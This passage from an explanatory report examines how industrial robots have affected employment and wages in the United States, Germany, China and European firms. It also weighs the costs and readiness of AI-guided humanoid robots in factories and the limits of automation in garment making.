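World density has since reached a new peak, according to IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

### Estimating a town's exposure to robots

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones in the mainland United States, areas in which most people both live and work. Comparing countries wouldn't reveal much about how robots affect jobs, because countries such as Germany and the United States differ in many other ways. The IFR counts robots by country and industry but not by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how exposed each zone was to robots between 1990 and 2007.

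They began with an area's mix of industries, measured before most of the robots arrived so that robots could not have changed it. They then multiplied each industry's share of local workers by the number of robots the industry had added per 1,000 workers, and added up the results:

exposure = sum over all industries of (share of local workers in the industry × new robots per 1,000 workers in the industry)

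They also subtracted the robots an industry would have needed just to keep pace with its growing output. The remainder measured how far robots had spread into the industry's work.

Suppose car makers added 16 robots per 1,000 workers, food makers added one, and other employers added none. Two towns both have 30% of their workers in factories:

| | Workers in car plants | Workers in food plants | Exposure |
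|---|---|---|---|
| Car town | 20% | 10% | 0.20 × 16 + 0.10 × 1 = 3.3 |
| Food town | 0% | 30% | 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 |

The two towns are equally industrial, but the car town's exposure is higher by three robots per 1,000 workers. If employment then does worse in the car town than in the food town, and the same pattern appears across hundreds of areas, robots are a plausible cause.

Changes in demand can distort the apparent effect of robots on employment. If a new American pickup truck sells well, its maker may buy robots and hire people at the same time, so robots would seem to create jobs when the cause was demand for the truck. In a slump, a struggling company might dismiss staff and buy robots to cut its costs, and the robots would seem to have caused job losses that were due to the slump.

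Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the growth in robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, where robots had generally spread further than in the United States. Strong sales of an American pickup have little effect on how many robots French car makers buy, but if robots get better at welding, both American and French car makers will want more of them. So the part of American robot growth that matches European growth is more likely to reflect better technology than local demand.

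The method can still give a wrong result if something else, such as competition from Asia, hurt car makers in Europe and America at the same time. Because the car industry has so many of the robots, anything else that hurt American car towns could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the areas most exposed to robots were not already on a different path before 1990, which makes this error less likely. They also found that the effect of robots was distinct from that of other machinery and technology.

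### American jobs and wages

One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered an area's employment rate, the share of its adults with a job, by about 0.39 percentage points compared with other areas. In the example, robots would lower the car town's rate by about 1.2 points relative to the food town's, or roughly 1,200 jobs if each town had 100,000 adults.

The estimated national effect is about half as large. One more robot per 1,000 workers cut the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, or $210 a year for someone earning $50,000. Robots make cars cheaper, so buyers across the country have more to spend on other things, which creates some jobs. Comparing two towns doesn't capture this benefit, because people in both can buy the cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it with a model of trade between areas, so the national figure depends on more assumptions than the local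 one.

The early version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) gave less certain figures, ranging from 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and from 0.25 to 0.5% for wages.

Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the later national estimate as 3.3 workers replaced per robot. If about 60% of adults work, there are about 1,670 adults for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2% of 1,670 is 3.3. American companies added about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007, or very roughly 120,000 robots, which implies about 400,000 lost jobs. Manufacturing employment fell by almost 3 million over the same years, so robots can explain only a small part of that decline.

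The estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot covers 1990 to 2007, and nobody has shown that it still holds. Many new robots also replace old ones. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to multiply 3.3 by the 38,500 robots installed in 2025 and conclude that they eliminated 127,000 jobs.

The losses were concentrated in the industrial Midwest, above all around Detroit, and in parts of the South with car plants. Blue-collar workers, such as welders, machinists and assemblers, and people without a college degree suffered most. Mark Muro (2017) of the Brookings Institution estimated in *Where the Robots Are* that Michigan had about 12% of the country's industrial robots, nearly as many as the entire American West. A national loss of 0.2 points is easy to miss, but losing those jobs in a few places greatly reduces employment there, especially if people don't move away to find work.

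### In Germany, young people missed out

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Robots reduced factory employment there, but new service jobs in the same areas fully made up for the loss, according to *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021). The study covered 1994 to 2014 and combined a similar measure of local exposure with detailed administrative records of individual workers. An earlier version, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), found the gains mainly in business services.

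Factory job losses were still substantial. A 2017 draft estimated that each robot replaced about two manufacturing jobs, for a total of roughly 275,000 over the two decades. That was close to a quarter of the fall in German manufacturing employment.

In Germany, robots led factories to hire fewer young people but did not make existing workers more likely to lose their jobs. Those workers tended to stay with the same employer, often in a different occupation, and Dauth and colleagues found that their new work was better by several measures. This is avoided hiring, as in Amazon's plans, but the German records come much closer to proving it because they show who stayed, who left and who never joined.

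In response, fewer young people entered vocational training and more went to university. Some may have ended up in better jobs than a factory would have offered, but others will have lost a route into well-paid work that didn't require a degree. Total employment held steady, but the people who took the service jobs may have earned less than factory workers.

### Longer hours for lower pay in China

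China's surge in robot use came later and faster. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang (2022) used surveys that followed Chinese households from 2010 to 2016. They measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots, roughly the gap between a typical worker and one more exposed than five in six workers.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
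| Being in the labour force | −1% |
| Having a job | −7.5% |
| Hourly earnings | −9% |
| Hours worked, among those still working | +14% |

Employment fell much more than labour force participation, so most of those without work must still have been looking for it. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours for lower hourly pay. A person who experienced both changes would have worked about 14% longer each week and earned about 4% more in total (0.91 × 1.14 ≈ 1.04), so monthly pay alone would not show the harm.

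Less educated workers bore most of the losses, and men and older workers did worse than average. Workers more exposed to robots were more likely to take technical training, and also to retire early. Household spending didn't fall, but borrowing rose by about 10%, so some families may only have delayed cutting back.

These effects are measured in different units from the American ones, so they may not be as much larger as they appear. A standard deviation in China may represent many more robots than the American unit of one per 1,000 workers. The survey also covered only a few years, which gave workers less time to find other work than the two decades studied in Germany.

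### Why the three countries differ

Factories in Germany and the United States responded to robots in fairly similar ways. The main difference was that other employers in Germany hired enough people to make up for the job losses, while those in the United States did not. Displaced American workers also had less to spend in local shops and restaurants.

Exports may be part of the reason for the difference between Germany and the United States. A German car maker that cuts its costs can sell more cars in France, China or America, and some of the money pays for engineers, accountants and IT contractors near the factory. Germany also makes many of its own robots, so some of the spending on them creates German jobs. An American company that buys a Japanese robot to make cars for Americans brings less new income into its area.

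Labour institutions probably explain much of what happened to existing workers. Most large German manufacturers have works councils, elected bodies that the employer must consult before dismissing anyone, and dismissing people is costly. A German company therefore has good reason to retrain an assembler whom an American company could more easily lay off. Many Chinese factory workers are migrants from the countryside with little job security. But three countries are too few to separate the effects of exports, labour law and training, since Germany differs from the other two in all of them.

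All three studies compare places or people more exposed to robots with those less exposed. These comparisons show how one group fared relative to the other, so estimating a national total requires an additional model.

### Robot buyers grow while their rivals shrink

Companies that buy robots tend to hire people, so research on individual companies often seems to contradict the American results. These companies hire because they take business from companies that don't buy robots.

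Suppose two firms each employ 1,000 people to make 10,000 washing machines. One installs robots that raise its output per worker by a quarter, then lowers its prices:

| | Machines made before | Workers before | Machines made after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 10,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 1,200 |
| Rival without robots | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Both firms | 20,000 | 2,000 | 21,000 | 1,800 |

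The firm with robots hires 200 people, so its manager can truthfully say that automation created jobs there, but the industry as a whole has still lost 200 jobs. A study that only compared the two firms would make the effect of robots on employment look even better, because it would attribute the rival's decline to its failure to automate, when its competitor's robots caused it.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found this pattern in France, in *Competing with Robots*. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but they employed about a fifth of all manufacturing workers. Employment grew at these firms but fell by more at their competitors, so overall the spread of robots was associated with fewer jobs. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) reported similar results for Spain in *Robots and Firms*. Manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10%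 on average, while non-adopters lost many jobs.

Growing companies are also more likely to buy robots, so part of an adopter's growth may have nothing to do with the robots. The rival's location matters too. If the second washing-machine firm is in another country, the first firm's country gains 200 jobs and the other loses 400. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) studied many kinds of modern production equipment in French factories in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*. They found that employment rose even across whole industries where companies faced foreign competition. That fits the German results, and it also means that some of the job losses may be among exporters in poorer countries, which would not show up in a comparison of German districts.

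### Robot hubs within the United States

The exposure measure assumes that plants in the same industry use about the same number of robots wherever they are. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, using Census Bureau survey data on robots in individual factories. They found that some places, which they call robot hubs, had far more robots than expected from their industries and number of factory workers.

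A factory was more likely to have robots if others in the same industry and the same urban area had them. Large factories were also much more likely to have them, while a factory's age made less difference. Robot hubs tended to have more integrators, which are companies that choose a robot, design the equipment around it, program it and get it working on a customer's production line. To be useful, a robot arm needs a gripper for the particular part, a device to hold the part in place, safety barriers and often a camera. Müller describes integrators as "quite often the bottleneck", particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

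Robot use in a hub could therefore lead to more robot use nearby. An integrator that opens near a car plant learns the trade there and then has the staff to install a robot at a small metalworking shop in the area. The same shop 300 miles away would pay more for travel and wait longer for repairs. But the survey shows only that integrators and robots are in the same places, and integrators may have moved to where the customers already were.

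Hubs also had higher union membership. Unions may make robots more attractive to employers by raising wages, or the two may go together because both are common in car plants. Either way, the result suggests that unions don't generally keep robots out, although the East Coast dockworkers' contract limits some machines directly.

Robot hubs complicate the American employment estimates. If two car towns have the same measured exposure to robots but one has twice as many, the measure is wrong for at least one of them. Random errors of this kind usually obscure a difference between areas rather than reverse it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that areas with higher exposure had more robot integrators, which suggests that their measure is right on average even if it misses local differences.

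### Newer estimates

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025), the most thorough recent summary of the evidence, combines 644 estimates of robots' effects on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of effects on wages from 19 of those studies. It finds signs that researchers were more likely to publish estimates showing that robots reduced employment or wages. After correction for this bias, the average effect on both was close to zero, smaller than the effect in the American study.

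Detroit could have lost jobs even though the average is near zero, because the 644 estimates cover firms, industries, regions and countries. In the washing-machine example, a study of adopters would find a gain and a study of rivals a loss, and the average would describe neither. The summary is good evidence that robots haven't caused mass unemployment across whole economies, but much weaker evidence about towns that depend on one heavily automated industry.

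At the revised density of 166 robots per 10,000 workers, Chinese factories could more than double their robots before reaching Germany's current level. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by an average of 5 to 10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua. Worldwide, the IFR forecasts installations of 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its forecast a year earlier of 575,000 for 2025 was about 5% too low, mostly because China bought more robots than expected.

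### What older robots can tell us about AI-guided ones

The employment data described here from America, Germany, China, France and Spain all ends in 2017 or earlier. Nearly all the robots in those years repeated movements that an engineer had programmed, and they needed each part to arrive in the right position. A robot guided by AI can use a camera to find a part that has shifted, or learn a movement from examples. The IFR expects better vision and easier programming to attract new kinds of customers.

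Using AI to make robots easier to program would help most where older robots were least useful, in small firms and in industries whose products change often. Suppose it costs $20,000 to program a robot for each new product. That is 20 cents apiece for a factory that makes 100,000 of the product, but $40 apiece for a workshop that makes 500, which will probably keep doing the job by hand. If AI cuts the programming cost to $2,000, the cost per item falls by only 18 cents for the factory but by $36 for the workshop.

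Robots that could handle chicken pieces and lettuce as reliably as car doors would also change which places are most exposed. An exposure measure based on the robots of the 1990s ranks Detroit highest and gives a low score to a town full of food plants, but with these newer robots the food town could become more exposed than Detroit. Small firms would depend less on a nearby integrator, so robots might spread beyond the hubs. The figure of 3.3 workers per robot would be no guide to job losses either, because a machine that can switch between tasks may replace more people, or fewer if it mostly does odd jobs in small workshops. The effect of humanoid robots would be hard to predict for the same reason.

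Other lessons from older robots also apply to robots that use AI. A company that cuts its costs with robots can take customers from its rivals, so hiring at companies that adopt robots will remain a poor guide to total employment. Where dismissing workers is expensive, the job losses are again likely to fall on people looking for their first job. Both effects take years to appear in employment data.

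So far, robot sales show no clear move into new industries. Growth in the food industry helped American installations recover in 2025, but in China installations fell by 37% at food and drink makers and by 92% at textile makers, according to Popa. Installations at Chinese food and drink makers had risen by 86% the year before, so they were still about 17% higher than in 2023.

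## Humanoid robots on factory lines

Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, but few do paid factory work, and those with published speeds are slower than people. A humanoid robot has two arms and usually a head, a torso and legs, although some models run on wheels. Manufacturers hope these robots can do many different jobs in factories designed for people. That depends on AI, because engineers could not program every movement the robots would need by hand.

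### From programmed movements to learned ones

A conventional robot arm repeats stored movements, so if a metal bracket lies three centimetres from its usual place, the gripper misses it. A robot guided by AI can instead use a learned policy, a program that turns current sensor readings into the robot's next movement. Engineers train the policy on examples instead of writing its rules themselves. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bracket in the tray" into commands for the arms and hands.

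Developers usually start with a model trained on huge numbers of images and captions from the web. It can pick out a bracket in a photograph, but it has no data on how to grip one. People then demonstrate the task by steering the robot with controllers, known as teleoperation, while a computer records the images and the movements. Developers use these recordings to train the model to predict what the operator did next. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023), one of the first models of this kind, output each movement as a short string of numbers, much as a chatbot outputs words.

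Later models produce a short sequence of movements at a time. The π0.5 model, which the American company Physical Intelligence published in 2025, plans 50 commands covering about one second. It then uses new camera images to plan the next sequence, so if the bracket has slipped, the robot can reach for its new position.

A robot that learns by copying people can make a small error that puts it in a position no operator demonstrated, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. When Physical Intelligence did this with a later model, π*0.6, and also had people correct the robot's mistakes, it more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

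Pretraining on web data helps robots most with unfamiliar objects and settings. RT-2 succeeded in about 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds and surroundings absent from its robot training data, compared with 32% for an earlier model without that pretraining. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 in about 100 homes and tested it in new ones, where it did roughly as well as a version trained in the test homes.

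These are large improvements, but a factory needs much higher reliability. If a task has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). On a line that repeats the task 40 times an hour, the robot would fail about four times an hour.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

The best-documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure 02 robots, made by the American company Figure, picked sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. The robots had to place each part within five millimetres of its correct position. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, loaded 90,000 parts and helped build 30,000 cars.

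The 1,250 hours equal 125 of the ten-hour shifts that the robots eventually worked. If the robots worked as fast as a person, they did about as much as one person would at one station in six months of weekdays.

It is unclear whether the robots kept up with BMW's required pace of three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 parts an hour. They averaged 72 an hour, 56% of that pace. But the totals work out at exactly three parts per car, so the robots may have spent much of the time waiting for the next car rather than moving slowly. Early testing would also lower the average.

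Figure aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human interventions. It published these targets but not the results. The second target is considerably harder to meet. A ten-hour shift at full pace has about 430 cycles, so a robot that only just met the accuracy target could still load parts wrongly four times a shift, and each error might require a person to step in. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space that heats up, failed most often.

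Neither Figure's account nor BMW's mentions what BMW paid. Figure has since retired the model. Its successor, Figure 03, does a harder job at the same plant, according to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. It takes unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a first demonstration. BMW's head of logistics at the plant said in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

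### Larger orders in China and America

UBTech, a company in Shenzhen, has been more open about speed. In January 2026 its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said its Walker S2 robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Manufacturers were ordering them anyway because they feared falling behind competitors, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTECH (2025) put the orders at more than 800 million yuan by November 2025. They are good evidence of what manufacturers expect from humanoids but weak evidence that the robots save money.

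UBTech delivered roughly a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026 and raised its full-year target for Walker S robots to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). MERICS's *UBTech* describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms as limited to pilots and concept tests. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that the model UBTech unveiled on 29 November can run for a full shift on one charge. Long battery life doesn't guarantee high uptime, the share of scheduled time a robot spends working, because a charged robot can still be broken or waiting for someone to reset it.

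In June, Agibot, the largest maker of humanoids, tested eight robots at a tablet factory in Nanchang, where they loaded, unloaded and moved tablets around the clock for six days. Setting up the first workstation took about four months, but later ones took one to two weeks, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That speed-up matters more than the six-day run if it also holds in other factories.

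The American company Agility Robotics has reported the most working time. Its Digit robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites by September 2026, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That is about 50 times the running time at BMW, but it equals only a year of full-time work by about 32 people, or fewer if Digit is slower than a person. Digit mainly carries totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods in warehouses and factories. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, it moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), which would mean about 500 errors if accuracy is the share of totes handled correctly.

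Much of Agility's revenue in 2025 came from its own investors. Of its $1.8 million in sales, $1.1 million came from parties linked to the company, as Sankar (2026) calculated in *Agility Robotics* from its financial filing. Its income from services, which includes any robot rental, was $213,349, enough to rent one robot for about two years at the $8,500 a month Agility now charges. Employers pay around $500,000 for a trial.

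Much bigger deployments are planned. One customer has ordered 1,000 Digits on a three-year contract worth more than $300 million. Agility hasn't disclosed the customer's name, according to GeekWire. The order depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility's shares as the robots go into service, so the real price is lower than the stated one. Schaeffler's plan with the robot maker Hexagon could also reach 1,000 machines, according to *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026).

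### Most shipped robots are not in factories

In October 2026, Sellers wrote in a magazine for personnel managers that humanoid shipments had quadrupled that year and that most of the machines were in laboratories and showrooms. The figures come from the research firm IDC. 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000 robots shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432.1% from a year earlier. That is more than a fivefold increase, and "quadrupled" fits two other firms' counts better.

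| Source | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Nearly 300% |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 272% |

The third row comes from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 shipments from China alone. Differences in which small or wheeled machines count as humanoid could explain part of the gap.

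IDC found that 69% of the 25,000 robots shipped in six months went to research and education, performances and exhibitions, and government centres where people operate robots to record training data. That share was 83.8% in 2025. Other uses are growing quickly, taking about 7,700 robots in those six months, compared with around 3,000 in the whole of 2025.

Those 7,700 include robots in shops and tourist attractions. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehousing at 5%, which comes to about 4,000 robots. By contrast, Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial, though "commercial" could include robots hired to entertain shoppers. Even if Counterpoint is right, factories may use the robots only for tests, as IDC found was mostly the case in Chinese industry in 2025. For comparison, factories install about 300,000 conventional industrial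 robots every six months.

Average prices are also misleading, because many of the humanoids sold are small models for classrooms and shows. The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in early 2026, down from about $37,000 a year before (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*), but a Digit costs about $200,000.

### What an hour of robot work costs

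A factory needs to know what it pays for the amount of work a person would do in an hour:

cost per useful hour = (price ÷ lifetime + yearly upkeep) ÷ (scheduled hours × uptime × relative speed)

Relative speed is the robot's output per hour divided by a person's. Crowe gives Agility's figures for a Digit that the customer buys: $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 to set it up, and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance over an assumed life of five years. That is $44,000 + $36,000, or $80,000 a year. If each daily shift adds up to 2,000 hours a year and uptime is 90%, the cost per useful hour is:

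| Shifts a day | Same speed as a person | Half speed | 30% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $44 | $89 | $148 |
| Two | $22 | $44 | $74 |
| Three | $15 | $30 | $49 |

Halving the speed doubles the cost because the factory pays the same $80,000 for half as much output. Sankar estimates that an American warehouse worker costs roughly $24 to $28 an hour, including benefits or agency fees. A robot as fast as a person would therefore be cheaper than the worker if it ran two shifts, but a robot at half that speed would be more expensive even if it ran three. The slower speeds are Tam's range for the Walker S2, so the table combines figures for two companies' robots and doesn't describe either exactly.

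The result is similar for rented robots. Sankar calculated that a Digit rented at $8,500 a month costs about $49 an hour on one shift, and matches the cost of human labour if it works around 330 hours a month. This assumes it works as fast as a person. At half that speed, it would have to work around 660 of the 730 hours in an average month.

A slow robot may also be unusable at any price if other machines depend on it. If a welding line needs new parts every 84 seconds, a robot that takes 168 seconds holds up the whole line unless the factory finds room for a second robot.

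The assumed five-year lifetime may also be optimistic. Agility wrote off $2.8 million in 2025, which Sankar interprets as older robots going out of use early. If a Digit lasted two years, it would cost $146,000 a year, and a useful hour on two shifts at full speed would cost $41 instead of $22. The calculation also leaves out the pay of anyone who watches the robots or clears up after them.

Prices could fall a great deal, however. Agility expects the parts for one Digit to cost $150,000 at first, $75,000 once it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Suppose a robot eventually sells for $50,000, costs $20,000 to set up and needs $15,000 of upkeep a year. With the purchase and setup spread over five years, it would cost $29,000 a year. If it worked two shifts a day at half a person's speed, it would cost $16 to do what a person does in an hour. At that price, American warehouses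 would have good reason to buy, but a factory whose workers cost $6 an hour would still be better off with people.

### The argument over general-purpose robots

People who expect humanoids to spread quickly point out that a factory doesn't have to be rebuilt around them. Sellers quotes the head of BMW's production network, who said that Spartanburg had shown a humanoid could operate "in an existing automotive manufacturing environment". A humanoid could also move between jobs. Suppose a factory has three tasks that each take two hours a day. Dedicated machines would cost $30,000 a year each, or $90,000 in total, and stand idle most of the day. One humanoid could do all three tasks for $80,000 a year. If there were only one task, a dedicated machine would be far cheaper. Hexagon's robotics president, Arnaud Robert, makes the same case for a fleet of humanoids that moves to wherever a factory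 has a bottleneck.

Software could also speed up adoption, because robot makers, like driverless truck companies, can send better software to machines already in use. An update that raised a robot's relative speed from 50 to 80% would cut the cost per useful hour of every robot of that model by more than a third, without new equipment. IDC now expects shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, about 50% more than its earlier forecast. Elon Musk wants Tesla alone to build 20,000 robots a week, or over a million a year, though in October 2026 he said reaching that rate would take at least a year.

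But few robots are general-purpose in practice so far. Each deployment Sellers describes covers one task in one controlled area. Wang Xingxing, the head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that his company's robots were less efficient than workers and needed retraining for every new task, according to Fortune (2026). If that remains true, the humanoid in the example can't replace three machines without three rounds of training, and a software update for one task does little to improve the others.

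Data for that training is scarce. The web supplied the text and pictures that chatbots learned from, but it has few records of how hard a hand should press on a clip or a cable. People have to produce them, usually by operating a robot in real time. China's data centres are an attempt to address this shortage, so the robots shipped there may contribute to later factory work even though they make nothing now.

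Hands and legs add mechanical problems. A hand needs many small motors and sensors in a tight space, and it takes most of the impacts. Legs make safety harder because a walking robot falls over when it loses power, perhaps onto someone, while a conventional arm bolted to the floor can stop in place. Existing safety rules for factory robots are mostly written for machines that stay upright when they stop. Agility's co-founder considers safety around people critical to wider use, according to The Robot Report.

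Many of the benefits of humanoid robots don't require legs. Hexagon's humanoid has wheels, and BMW is using it at Leipzig to carry spoilers between production lines. General Motors is trying robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. Ben Armstrong, who directs a research centre on industry at MIT, said humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". The research firm Gartner expects wheeled machines built for one purpose to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses for now. It predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in regular production work in factories or supply chains by 2028.

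A learned policy can also run on an ordinary robot arm. IDC estimated that in 2025 Chinese industry spent 3.62 billion yuan on conventional industrial robots with this kind of AI, and 2.11 billion on humanoids and similar new designs. AI could therefore bring robots into many more factories even if humanoids remain rare, and humanoid shipments would be a poor measure of that change.

The new robots are likely to spread unevenly between countries. Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. In July the United States blocked new certifications for foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, on security grounds. IDC's *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) expects the rule to reduce sales of humanoids more than sales of any other type of robot it tracks, because American makers also depend on Chinese motors and batteries. Higher wages give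 American factories more reason to buy humanoids, but they may have to pay more for the robots. ABI Research argues that keeping out cheap imports won't solve the industry's main difficulties, because most robot projects fail after the purchase, when a company tries to fit the machines into its operations, and there are too few engineers who can do that work.

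## Clothing factories and the technology gap between rich and poor countries

Robots that are too slow to pay for themselves in an American warehouse are even less likely to do so in a Bangladeshi clothing factory, where wages are lower. A man who irons clothes near Dhaka, the capital, earns about $118 a month, as Biswas (2026) reports in *Harte Zeiten für die Frauen an den Nähmaschinen*. Yet Bangladesh's clothing export industry, which employs about 4 million people, has automated much of its sweater knitting and cutting. Whether a machine is worth buying at such low wages depends on how well it can handle the material, what it costs and how many workers it replaces.

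### Why cloth resists machines

Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it bends, slips and stretches, and it lies differently each time someone puts it down. By contrast, a metal bracket keeps its shape, so a robot that has located one end can calculate where the other is. Cut pieces of cloth also cling together in the stack, so a gripper may pick up two. Lou Lingtong, general manager of the Chinese sewing technology company Aitu, said in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) that "handling fabric is like picking up tofu." The gripper has to hold the cloth firmly enough to keep it from slipping, but gently enough not to deform it.

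Sewing is even harder to automate. To attach a sleeve, a sewer has to match two curved edges that may differ in length, feed both under the needle, and smooth out puckers as they form. The cloth changes shape throughout, so a robot can't simply repeat a stored movement.

Other stages avoid these problems. An automatic cutter follows a computer file to cut layers of cloth that lie flat on a table. A sweater-knitting machine starts with yarn, and its needles hold the loops as the panel grows, so it never has to pick up a loose piece. Wood (2025), describing a BRAC University study, reports that only three of ten production stages in Bangladesh are fully automated. Spinning, dyeing and fabric finishing have advanced furthest. Sewing, which employs the most people, is only partly automated.

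Engineers can also make sewing simpler. In template sewing, a worker still has to clamp the cloth in a frame, but the machine then stitches a programmed path. In July 2026, Aitu's robots were on trial at several Chinese clothing manufacturers, where they loaded and unloaded template machines, positioned material for machines that attach pockets, and moved cut pieces to presses.

Aitu says that, for one type of product and fabric, its robots separated pieces successfully 97% of the time. At that rate, a station that handles 100 pieces an hour would still fail three times an hour. A robot trained on one material may also struggle with another, and the industry changes its fabrics every season. Lou said the robots could do individual steps well but could not run a whole production flow without people. The robots mostly feed sewing machines, and nobody has yet shown that they can make ordinary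 clothes from start to finish at a competitive price.

### The forecast of 2016

Ten years earlier, researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, had expected faster progress. In *ASEAN in Transformation*, Chang, Rynhart and Huynh (2016) reported that most salaried workers in textiles, clothing and footwear in three Southeast Asian countries held jobs at high risk of automation. *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (UN News, 2016) placed this risk over the next couple of decades and noted that the ILO did not consider mass displacement imminent.

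The percentages rest on earlier work by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. They asked machine-learning specialists which of 70 American occupations computers could take over, then used a statistical model to extend the answers to 702 occupations. The ILO applied the results to Southeast Asian labour surveys and counted an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was at least 70%. This probability measures exposure and ignores wages, so a sewing machine operator in Phnom Penh gets the same score as one in Los Angeles, although replacing the American with a machine saves far more money.

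| Country | Workers at the time | At high risk | Approximate employment in the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 3.7 million (2014) | 64% | Nearly 4 million, without footwear |
| Vietnam | 2.6 million (2013) | 86% | About 3 million, without footwear |
| Cambodia | 749,000 (2012) | 88% | 900,000 to 1 million |

The recent figures come from governments and industry associations, whose definitions differ from the ILO's, so they can't give exact growth rates. But they would probably show a loss of even a quarter of the jobs, and there is no sign of one.

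The forecast has about ten years left, so it could still come true, but some of its supporting predictions were for earlier dates. Chang and colleagues calculated that sewing robots would save American factories money immediately, would probably save money in China after 2020, and would break even in Thailand by 2025. They also suggested that Adidas's Speedfactory, an automated shoe factory in Germany, might be the start of production moving back to rich countries. Adidas opened a second one in the United States, then closed both by 2020 and transferred some of the technology to suppliers in Asia. In 2026 sewing robots were still in trials in China, so the ILO's timing for these machines was too early.

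### A sewing robot at three wages

The ILO's calculation used a pair of machines from the American company SoftWear Automation, one to handle the fabric and one to sew. Together they cost about $90,000 and would last about five years, which comes to $18,000 a year before repairs and interest. The researchers assumed that the pair would run day and night and replace three sewers, each working an eight-hour shift.

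The table assumes that a machine is worth buying when it costs less than the workers it replaces. It uses the Bangladeshi presser's wage, the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and, for China in 2026, a roughly assumed wage of $900 a month.

| | One worker, per year | Three workers, per year | Gain or loss from replacing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $1,416 | $4,248 | −$13,752 |
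| China | $10,800 | $32,400 | +$14,400 |
| United States | $15,080 | $45,240 | +$27,240 |

At the Chinese wage that Chang and colleagues used, $491 a month in 2013, the robots would have lost about $300 a year. Rising pay therefore makes buying them much more attractive in China even if the robots don't improve. In Bangladesh, the pair of robots would have to cost less than about $21,000.

A factory that ran the robots for a single shift would lose money in all three countries, though it would make money in the United States at the higher wages many sewers there earn. The calculation also assumes that the robots work as fast as people on every garment, which nobody has demonstrated.

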